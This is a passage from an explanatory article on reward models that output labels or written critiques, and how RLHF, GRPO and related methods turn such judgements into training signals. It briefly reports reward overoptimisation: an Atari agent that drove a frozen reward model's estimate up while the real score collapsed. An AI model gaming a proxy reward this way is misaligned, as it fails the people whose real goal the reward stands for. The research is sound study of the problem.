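# Non-numerical reward models: labels and written feedback as training signals

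## How judgements of a model's outputs become training signals

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges another model's outputs so that training can improve them. Developers mostly use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those systems have learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Most reward models return a single number for each output, called a scalar reward. A smaller group, non-numerical reward models, return either a label from a short fixed list ("good", "bad", "B is better") or a written critique that explains what is right or wrong with the output. Advocates claim that labels and critiques guide learning better than a score alone, are easier to interpret, and make it easier for people to correct a model. The usual training procedure works with numbers, so developers must either convert these judgements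 into numbers or find another way to train on them.

That procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: a system acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write responses, rate those with the reward model, and adjust the language model based on the ratings. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, written π, and is treated here as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Improving it means making some responses more likely and others less likely.

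### From a preference to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and drafts an apology that promises a new date. Response B tells the student to say they didn't have time, and adds that professors have to deal with it. A person compares the two and prefers A.

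The training data now contain only a prompt, a winner and a loser, with no numerical score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to earlier work that set out to infer a goal from qualitative feedback, such as pairwise preferences, instead of numerical rewards. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that people generally do poorly when they train a system by giving it scalar rewards directly, partly because the rewards they give change with the system's current behaviour.

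The reward model introduces the numerical score. It is used because a policy in training produces far more responses than people can read. According to Leike and colleagues, one of the main attractions of this approach is that the user trains a separate model to recognise what they want, and that model then gives feedback on every attempt. In the standard design, which Lambert sets out in code, the reward model is a language model with a new final layer. The model reads the prompt and a response, and the new layer converts its internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, or scalar.

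To fit these scores to the preferences, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for response $y$. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming a noisy judge who perceives each response's reward as $r$ plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability that the judge picks a given response is exactly the sigmoid of its score minus the other response's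 score.

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs that people have judged:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol φ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step pushes the preferred output's score up and the other's down. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, so worse mistakes get larger corrections.

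This formula requires numerical scores because it subtracts one from another, and "polite" minus "curt" has no value. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The absolute value of such a reward therefore has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, and checking its calibration and downstream effects, rather than interpreting its raw scores.

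Much of the person's judgement never reaches the score. Someone who finds B appalling and someone who only just prefers A produce the same data. Annotators sometimes grade responses, say 5 for A and 2 for B. Meta's Llama 2 project used such differences as a margin, which here would mean subtracting 3 from the score gap inside σ. With the margin, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a loss of 2.3 instead of 0.37, and the loss stays high until the reward model has moved the two scores much further apart. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale, and that the most common practice is still to reduce grades to a winner and a loser. The reason for the preference (B offers no apology and no new date) does not enter the loss.

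### From scores to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan would be to train the policy to get the highest score it can. This goes wrong, because the reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for the person. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it: the reward model's estimate of performance kept climbing while the real game score collapsed. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for straying too far from where the policy began. The full objective is

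$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward, where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ and over the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters θ, writes to them. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, typically the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much $\pi_\theta$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

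In this example, A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy writes A 40% of the time, and β is 0.5. With the earlier scores, three policies compare as follows under the objective.

| Policy | Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Best possible | 0.77 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

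Always writing A earns the most reward, 0.48 more than the unchanged policy, but the penalty of 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 cancels nearly all of that gain. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the exact best policy. The products are 0.4 × 11.0 = 4.4 for A and 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.3 for B, so the best policy writes A 77% of the time.

This objective relies more on the numerical value of the reward than Bradley-Terry did, because it averages rewards over responses and trades reward against divergence at the fixed rate β. The size of the gap between two rewards therefore matters as well as its direction. If the gap between A and B were twice as large, the best policy would write A 94% of the time. Adding a constant to every score still makes no difference, since it cancels in the rescaling.

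With real language, the rescaling would have to cover every possible response, which nobody can compute, so developers sample some responses and adjust the policy slightly. REINFORCE, the simplest method that Zeng and colleagues describe, multiplies the score of a sampled response by a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely. A score of 2 moves them twice as far as a score of 1, and a negative score moves them in the opposite direction. A sentence of criticism cannot replace the score because it cannot multiply the gradient.

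Raw scores make noisy multipliers, though, precisely because their zero point is arbitrary. If every score happens to be positive, every sampled response gets a push upwards, including the poor ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, and what remains is the advantage: how much better a response was than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the baseline, at some cost in memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids that network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them with one another:

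$$\hat{A}^j = \frac{r^j - \mathrm{mean}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}{\mathrm{std}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}$$

$G$ is the number of responses in the group, $r^j$ the reward of the $j$-th one, $\hat{A}^j$ its advantage, and std the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the student, and the reward model scores them 1.2 (response A), 0.4 (response B), 0.9 and −0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.64, so the advantages are 1.09, −0.16, 0.62 and −1.55. Response B has a positive score, but training makes it slightly less likely because the other replies scored higher on average. If the other three had scored lower than B, training would have made it more likely. If all four had scored the same, every numerator would be zero and the group would give the policy no direction to move in.

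GRPO then applies each response's advantage to all of its tokens, so in response B the words about being busy, which are a usable excuse, get the same −0.16 as the remark that professors have to deal with it. For each token, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and caps the gain from moving that ratio far from 1. The cap limits how far a single batch can move the policy. GRPO also applies the KL penalty at this step.

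GRPO does without PPO's second network, but it still needs numerical rewards. Zeng and colleagues say at one point that it does not require an estimated reward model, yet their listing of the algorithm takes a reward model's parameters as an input. The rewards can come from a reward model or, on a mathematics problem, from a program that checks the answer. In both cases the formula subtracts, averages and divides them, so a label or a critique must first be mapped to numbers. Much of the work on non-numerical reward models consists of choosing that mapping, or of redesigning the training so that it needs no explicit score.

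### Reward models that write

The designs described so far attach a scoring layer to a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls them discriminative. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and uses it to judge. Given the student's question and both responses, it might write that B offers neither an apology nor a new date and would probably annoy the professor, then conclude "A is better". According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, these models typically produce reasoning that ends in a critique and a preference label. The closing label or score is the verdict. Developers now mostly train these judges with reinforcement learning as well, rewarding them when the label matches the one in the preference data. In many systems, a later step converts the verdict into a scalar, and the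 policy's update then works as described above.

The term "non-numerical reward model" comes from the survey literature. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models along four dimensions: whether the reward is numerical or non-numerical, whether rules or data supply it, whether it covers a whole response or its parts, and whether there is an explicit reward model at all. Its standard example of an implicit reward model is Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The survey's non-numerical category includes models that learn from written critiques to assess a response and suggest repairs. Numbers are hard to avoid even in this category. In one of the survey's examples, Akyürek and colleagues trained a critique writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward that measured how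 similar the response revised with the critique's help was to the response people preferred.

Ji and colleagues mention only natural language under this heading. But labels such as "unsafe" are also non-numerical, so the wider sense of the term covers any reward model that outputs a category or text, though some borderline cases are hard to classify. Several entries in the survey's bibliography look like placeholders, including one to a "Doe, J." with no place of publication, so the survey is a better source for vocabulary than for facts about particular systems.

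The split appeared a year earlier in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which divided preference models into numerical, non-numerical and implicit ones. Ji and colleagues follow its wording closely. Surveys still define the categories differently. Jiang and colleagues use "implicit" to mean prompting an existing language model to act as the judge, which is quite different from Direct Preference Optimization. Another survey, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), separates scalar from generative reward models and adds a semi-scalar type with two output heads, one for a score and one for a critique.

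Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that language is the natural way for people to give feedback, and that users could give it much more efficiently if a system learned to translate their words into the rigid format of a reward model's training data. They also thought language might make reward models substantially easier to interpret, though they briefly cautioned about rationalisations. In their proposal, users' words helped train the reward model, but the reward model still gave the agent a scalar.

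## What counts as a non-numerical reward

A reward model is best classed as non-numerical if it outputs text, or if it picks from a short list of values and the distances between them have no fixed meaning. Those values can still be written as numbers. A judge that answers "good" or "bad" could print 1 or 0 instead, and a 4 from another judge may mean only "fairly good". Bradley-Terry scores are numerical, because a gap of a given size always stands for the same predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response.

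### Labels, ranks and distances

The test comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured, and its members still disagreed in their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, attributed the disagreement to the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by how freely the numerals can be changed while still serving their purpose. A statistic is appropriate only if it remains valid under all of those changes. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, where inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion should not depend on which unit someone uses.

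| Scale | Harmless changes to the numerals | What one may compute | Example among reward signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap | Counts, the most common class | Type of error: "factual", "tone" |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Also medians and percentiles | "Poor", "fair", "good" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also means and standard deviations | Bradley-Terry score |
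| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios | Number of tests passed |

The numbers assigned to ordered labels matter when training averages them. Suppose a judge grades replies as poor, fair or good. One policy writes two fair replies, and another writes one poor reply and one good one. Coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 gives both policies an average of 2. With 1, 2 and 10, the second policy has the higher average, 5.5 to 2, and with 1, 9 and 10, the first does, 9 to 5.5. All three codings preserve the order of the grades, and the judge's output gives no basis for choosing between them.

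GRPO's advantage formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, so it assumes they are on an interval scale. A stronger scale isn't necessary, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each leaves the advantages unchanged.

Statisticians have long argued about whether to treat these scales as rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply Stevens's terms ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, and wrote that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. For rewards, the scales are probably most useful for finding hidden assumptions. For example, a developer who averages "poor", "fair" and "good"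 is assuming something about the size of the steps that the judge did not supply.

### Output, mapping and update

Discussions of non-numerical rewards often fail to distinguish what the evaluator outputs, where that output becomes a quantity, and what changes the policy's weights. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates these stages for human feedback. It treats the feedback as a measurement, which the system translates into a form that can update a reward model. The reward model then trains the policy.

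*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, defines feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a member of some set. The set can contain almost any kind of feedback, including scores, rankings and sentences. But developers can train a model directly on the feedback only if it is "optimizable", meaning that they can use it to state an optimisation problem.

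Here is how four pipelines might handle the curt reply to the professor, response B in the earlier example.

| Pipeline | Evaluator's output | Where it becomes a quantity | What changes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.4 | Inside the reward model | A gradient multiplied by an advantage |
| Written judge with a scalar reward | "No apology and no new date. A is better." | After the judge, where a rule gives A 1 and B 0 | A gradient multiplied by an advantage |
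| Label as a class | "Fail" | In the loss, which treats passing and failing responses differently | The gradient of a classification loss |
| Critique as training text | "No apology and no new date." | In the policy's input, as tokens | A gradient that makes B likelier when the policy sees this critique |

All ordinary ways of training a neural network use gradients, which are lists of numbers, so "non-numerical" can sensibly describe only the evaluator's output, not the whole pipeline. For example, when a team runs GRPO on the verdicts of a judge that writes critiques, the reward model is non-numerical, but its verdicts are converted to scalar rewards for training.

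### Hard cases

A program that runs tests on a model's answer and returns 1 or 0 looks numerical, and *Bridging the Gap* classes good/bad judgements coded this way as numerical feedback. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, treat the same 1 or 0 as the name of a class. (A test program is not strictly a reward model, because nobody trained it, though *Sailing by the Stars* defines the term broadly enough to include it.)

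Zhai and colleagues criticize GRPO for scaling each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A token in a correct answer that has become less likely gets a weaker upward update, when a stronger one would help, while a token in a wrong answer that has become more likely gets a stronger downward update, with no upper limit. In training, they measured an average gradient weight of 0.69 for tokens in correct answers whose ratio had fallen below 0.8, and 1.36 for tokens in wrong answers whose ratio had risen above 1.2, compared with about 1 for typical tokens. These extreme cases made up only 0.22% of the tokens in correct answers and 0.34% of those in wrong ones.

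Their alternative, REAL, uses the 1 or 0 only to sort responses into a passing set and a failing set. Each response gets a score $\bar{s}$, the average over its tokens of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The score is positive if the update has made the response more likely overall. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{\text{pass}} e^{-\bar{s}/\tau}\Big) + \log\Big(1+\sum_{\text{fail}} e^{\bar{s}/\tau}\Big)$$

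where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates the two sets. The first term falls as passing responses become more likely, and the second falls as failing responses become less likely. No reward value appears anywhere in the formula. The test program could print "blue" and "green" instead of 1 and 0 and training would be identical, provided the code specified which set to promote. (That proviso makes the labels slightly more than nominal: one class has to be better than the other.)

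If one response in a group of four passes and τ is 0.5, the REAL loss gives the passing response a weight of 1 and each failing response a weight of 0.5 at the start of an update, when every $\bar{s}$ is zero. No response's weight can exceed 1/τ, which is 2 here. GRPO's advantages for the same group are 1.73 and −0.58, whichever two numbers stand for pass and fail. The methods differ more when all four responses pass, because GRPO's advantages are all zero while the REAL formula still gives each response a weight of 0.4.

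After training with REAL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved an average of 52.6% of problems at the first attempt on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.1% after training with GRPO. GSPO, a GRPO variant that still uses numerical rewards, reached 51.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, REAL led GSPO by 1.7 percentage points. Evidently, numerical rewards can achieve most of the improvement over plain GRPO. The test program's output is a label under both REAL and GRPO, but GRPO does arithmetic on that label.

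Surveys classify ratings such as "4 out of 5" differently. *Sailing by the Stars* lists a sentence that rates a response 3 out of 5 as an example of a critique, apparently because the rating is written as a sentence. *Bridging the Gap* counts star ratings of translations as numerical, since the researchers who collected them averaged the stars into a score. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) puts ratings under "cardinal" feedback, which shows how good a response is as well as how it ranks, and includes verbal labels from "poor" to "good" in the same group.

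By the distance test, the rating is an ordered label unless someone has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that annotators use scales inconsistently and tend to drift towards the middle, which is a reason to doubt that the steps are equal. Writing the rating out in words doesn't change how it is classified. "Passed 4 of 5 tests" is a count and therefore a number, although the fifth test may matter far more than the other four.

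Many generative reward models end their output with a letter in double square brackets, so that a program can find it. The output is text, so the reward model is non-numerical, but the program often keeps only the letter or a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos. Both might receive a reward of 0.8, and the policy would learn nothing about the difference.

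Some judges return both a number and written feedback. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains models to imitate how people behave, with a judge that gives a scalar reward and comments on what went well, what went wrong and how to improve. Classifying such a judge as numerical or non-numerical seems pointless, because what matters is which of its outputs the training uses.

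A vector of scores is numerical but not scalar, so Ji and colleagues put models with several output values on the numerical side of their taxonomy. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for politeness and 0.4 for honesty, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second reply scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.65. If politeness counts four times as much as honesty, the first scores higher, 0.80 to 0.64. So a vector also needs a mapping to a single score, even though its entries are already numbers. "Non-scalar" would be a reasonable name for the wider group that includes vectors, labels and critiques.

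Of the methods whose reward is plainly numerical, reward code uses language most prominently. In Eureka, a language model reads a description of a task, writes a program that computes the reward, and revises the program after reading summaries of how training went. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as language that defines the task, but concede that it overlaps with language used as a training signal. During training, the program is the evaluator and returns a number. The language is used before that step, as in the 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues for feedback in plain language. Tayal and colleagues note that the code must compile and run, which a computer can readily check, and must also reflect what the person meant.

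### How much of the language reaches the policy

Tayal and colleagues use the term "verbal reinforcement learning" for any method in which a system improves through natural-language feedback. They arrange the methods that change a model's weights by how much each compresses the feedback.

Training methods differ in how much they compress feedback. In the least compressed form, developers train on triples of an input, a critique of a first attempt and a revised answer, and the critique stays in the training text. In self-improvement, which compresses more, the model writes several attempts, feedback determines which to keep, and the model trains on those. Process supervision reduces the feedback to a score for each step of a solution. Preference shaping compresses the most, reducing a comparison of two whole responses to a single scalar. Compression also has advantages, on this view, since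 scalars are easier to collect at scale, and a model that trains on full critiques may learn to follow wrong ones.

The spectrum is useful for showing how long feedback stays in words, but it is a poor measure of information. Self-improvement, which keeps or discards each attempt, conveys one bit per attempt, yet it sits nearer the uncompressed end than scores for ten steps of a solution, which can convey much more. The scalar end also includes Direct Preference Optimization, which never computes an explicit reward. Many pairwise preferences begin as a click on the better response, so there was no language to compress. Tayal and colleagues suggest that rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much a signal loses when compressed, could quantify the losses, and they list this as an open problem.

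*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports a rougher measurement on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compared the same two responses and each gave a choice, a score and written reasons. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the majority's choice. An individual annotator's choice supplied most of the useful information, and the scores and reasons added only a little, partly because the target was a tally of choices. Reducing a judgement to a label therefore loses little information if the developer only wants to recover a label. When the researchers instead predicted how strongly an annotator preferred the winner, the written reasons added 0.89 bits beyond the choice, but practically nothing after the researchers shuffled them among annotators.

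### The reward hypothesis

These distinctions are arguably superficial. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. If this is right, then "good", "4 out of 5" and a page of criticism are all rough reports of one underlying number.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including gambles over outcomes, and require the preferences to satisfy these axioms:

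- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two possible futures scales the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor.

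The last axiom is necessary only if the reward must depend on the latest step alone. A reward model that scores a whole response doesn't have this restriction, so the first four axioms matter most for chatbots. If preferences satisfy those four, a utility function can represent them, and it is unique except for its unit and zero point, which makes it an interval scale in Stevens's terms.

The proof also shows that the distances come from choices between gambles. Suppose a person is indifferent between receiving response B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of response A and a 30% chance of no response. B then lies 70% of the way from no response to A. An annotator who marks B as "bad", or picks A over B, hasn't compared B with a gamble. A number for B may exist, but it can't be inferred from the label, so somebody still has to choose one.

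*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true when the goal is one fixed way of behaving, because the reward can be +1 for each action that matches the behaviour and −1 for any other. This reward is correct, but writing it down requires knowing the right action in every situation, which is usually what training is supposed to find.

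Other critics doubt that a suitable scalar always exists. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) focuses on completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equal. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang: a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A critique can record that one response is kinder and the other more accurate without ranking them, but scalar rewards always rank them or tie them.

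Hard limits can violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least zero. Policy P scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and policy Q scores 3 and −1, so only P meets the limit and the developer must choose it. If each is mixed half and half with a cautious policy that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, the mixture with P scores 0.5 and 0.5, and the mixture with Q scores 1.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the developer now prefers the one with Q because it is more helpful. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that their account does not always cover such goals. Abel and colleagues do not want to abandon scalar rewards because of such cases, but they ask researchers to notice what a scalar cannot express and to stay open to other languages for describing goals.

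Luo and colleagues go further and argue that the hypothesis took hold when algorithms could use only scalars, whereas language models can now take in feedback as text. However, they also show that their own method's target policy maximises an implicit reward, the log-probability of receiving positive feedback. A scalar can thus appear in the mathematics of a pipeline even when no judge was asked for one, which counts against any claim to have escaped scalar rewards altogether. When a judge outputs "good" and training then uses 1, the label is still not a measurement, because the developer chose that number.

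## Turning discrete labels into numbers

The simplest mapping gives each label a fixed number. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this mapping to train agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. After each attempt, a second language model read the full record and the final score, and marked every step GOOD or BAD. In a successful attempt, helpful steps were GOOD, and irrelevant or harmful steps were BAD. In a failed attempt, only steps that corrected or limited an error were GOOD. The software then replaced GOOD with +1 and BAD with −1.

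The paper argues that these codes give a clear direction without arbitrary magnitudes that could bias the gradient, and that a continuous score would need careful calibration for each kind of task. But +1 and −1 are magnitudes too, and the experiments also allowed 0 as the code for BAD. That choice would matter if training simply added up the codes. An attempt with six GOOD steps and four BAD ones totals 6 if BAD is 0, but 2 if BAD is −1. A short attempt with three GOOD steps totals 3 either way, so it scores lower than the longer attempt if BAD is 0 and higher if BAD is −1. AgentEvolver avoids this problem by subtracting a mean from every code and dividing by a standard deviation, which gives identical results for both pairs of codes.

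### When the choice of codes matters

With three or more labels, the choice of codes can change which of two policies ranks higher, even if the codes keep the same order and are normalised. Suppose policy P writes a good response 40% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, while policy Q always writes an acceptable one. If bad, acceptable and good are coded as 0, 1 and 2, P averages 0.8 and Q averages 1, so Q ranks higher. If they are coded as 0, 1 and 3, P averages 1.2 and Q still averages 1, so P ranks higher.

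Q has the higher average if "acceptable" lies more than 0.4 of the way from "bad" to "good", because P's chance of a good response is 0.4. The codes 0, 1 and 2 put "acceptable" halfway, while 0, 1 and 3 put it a third of the way. A developer who picks 0, 1 and 2 because they look neutral is therefore assuming that an acceptable response is worth exactly as much as an even chance of a good or a bad one.

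With two labels there is no middle position to choose, and GRPO removes whatever else the codes contain. Let the codes be $g$ for good and $b$ for bad, with $g$ larger, and let $q$ be the share of good responses in a group. The mean reward is $b + q(g-b)$ and the standard deviation is $(g-b)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The advantages are then

$$\hat{A}_{\text{good}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{bad}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

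Neither $g$ nor $b$ appears in the result. The size of the update now depends on how rare each label is within the group. If one response in a group of eight is good, its advantage is 2.65 and each bad response gets −0.38. If seven are good, each good response gets 0.38 and the bad one gets −2.65.

A group with three labels behaves differently. The table shows the advantages for a group of two bad responses, one acceptable response and one good response.

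| Codes (bad, acceptable, good) | Each bad response | Acceptable response | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| 0, 1, 3 | −0.82 | 0 | 1.63 |
| 0, 1, 4 | −0.76 | −0.15 | 1.68 |

Training makes the acceptable response more likely under the first set of codes, leaves its probability unchanged under the second, and makes it less likely under the third. Changing the codes barely affects the good and bad responses, so a developer who watched only those would probably miss the effect on the acceptable one.

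### Mixing labels with other rewards

Even with only two labels, the choice of codes matters when a developer adds another reward before normalising. Suppose a judge marks one program "good" for readability and another "bad", while the first passes 20% of its tests and the second passes 90%. If the codes are 1 and 0 and the developer adds the share of tests passed, the readable program scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.9. If the codes are 0.5 and 0, the readable program scores only 0.7 and ranks below the other. The gap between the codes sets how much readability counts relative to tests passed, and in this example the readable program ranks higher only when the gap is above 0.7.

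Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to those a task already supplies, raises the same issue. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a person watched recordings of an agent playing two Atari games and marked its actions and situations as good or bad. A set of neural networks learned to predict these labels. In addition to the game's own reward, the agent received a bonus of 1 whenever its action matched the predicted best one and the networks agreed closely enough, and 0 otherwise. In Bowling, the agent scored about 180, against about 150 for a human expert.

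In that scheme, an action gets a bonus of 0 either when the networks reject it with high confidence or when their confidence is low. The person could also answer "not sure", but Xiao and colleagues left those answers out of training. That seems wiser than coding them as 0.5, which would have treated a lack of opinion as a middling opinion.

AgentEvolver also mixes rewards. Besides the label on each step, every attempt has a reward for its final outcome. The system normalises the two separately and combines them for step $t$ as

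$$\hat{r}_t = \alpha\,\hat{r}^{\text{label}}_t + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\;\hat{r}^{\text{outcome}}$$

where $T$ is the last step and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ is 1 on that step and 0 on all others. The advantage of a step is the sum of these rewards from that step to the end. Separate normalisation removes the codes from the calculation and moves the exchange rate into α, where a developer can see it and tune it.

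In tests with a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve operating apps, an α of 0.3 gave a 45% success rate after 20 training steps, compared with 28% for training on outcomes alone. By the end of training, the success rate with an α of 0.3 had fallen to 43%, while outcomes alone gave 55% and an α of 0.1 or 0.2 gave about 59%. Zhai, Tao and colleagues suggest that a high α makes the agent overfit to the judge's rules of thumb. The labels were useful as a supplement to checking whether the task got done, but a poor replacement for it. Averaged over AppWorld and a second benchmark, the same model succeeded 53.0% of the time when trained on labels alone, 57.4% on outcomes alone and 62.0% on both.

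The weight a given α gives the labels still depends on the normalisation. The paper's method section divides by the standard deviation of whole-attempt averages, whereas its account of the experiments mentions normalisation over individual steps. For example, if four attempts of ten steps each have five, six, seven and eight GOOD steps, the averages of the ±1 codes are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.22, while the individual codes have a standard deviation of 0.95, so the same α would give the labels about four times as much weight under the method section's version.

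### Groups in which every label is the same

As with equal scores, a group of identical labels gives the policy nothing to learn from (the KL penalty can still pull it back towards the reference policy). This happens more often than one might expect. If each response is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ are good with probability $p^N$ and all are bad with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of a constant group is therefore

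$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

| Chance that a response is good | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

When a policy succeeds 90% of the time and each group has eight responses, 43% of groups are wasted. The formula is symmetrical, so the share is the same at a 10% success rate. Learning therefore slows when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

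Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes the waste worse. If the policy succeeds 99% of the time on half of its prompts and 81% of the time on the other half, its average is still 90%, but 55% of groups of eight responses have identical labels. Larger groups help but require generating and judging more responses. A developer could also choose prompts of medium difficulty, or use a loss such as REAL that still updates the policy when every response passes.

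Judge errors are a particular problem when the policy is strong. If all eight responses are good but the judge wrongly marks 5% of good responses as bad, there is a 34% chance of at least one mistake in the group. If there is exactly one, the mislabeled response gets an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages a good response when the group should have had no effect.

Finer labels make ties rarer. If the judge splits the 90% of responses it labeled "good" into 60% "excellent" and 30% "good", the chance that eight responses all get the same label falls from 43% to 1.7%. But with three labels, someone has to choose a number for the middle one.

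### Using the judge's probabilities

A language model that acts as a judge assigns a probability to each possible next token before it writes one. A developer can read off the probabilities of the label tokens and use them in place of the label itself. The reward becomes an average of the codes, weighted by probability:

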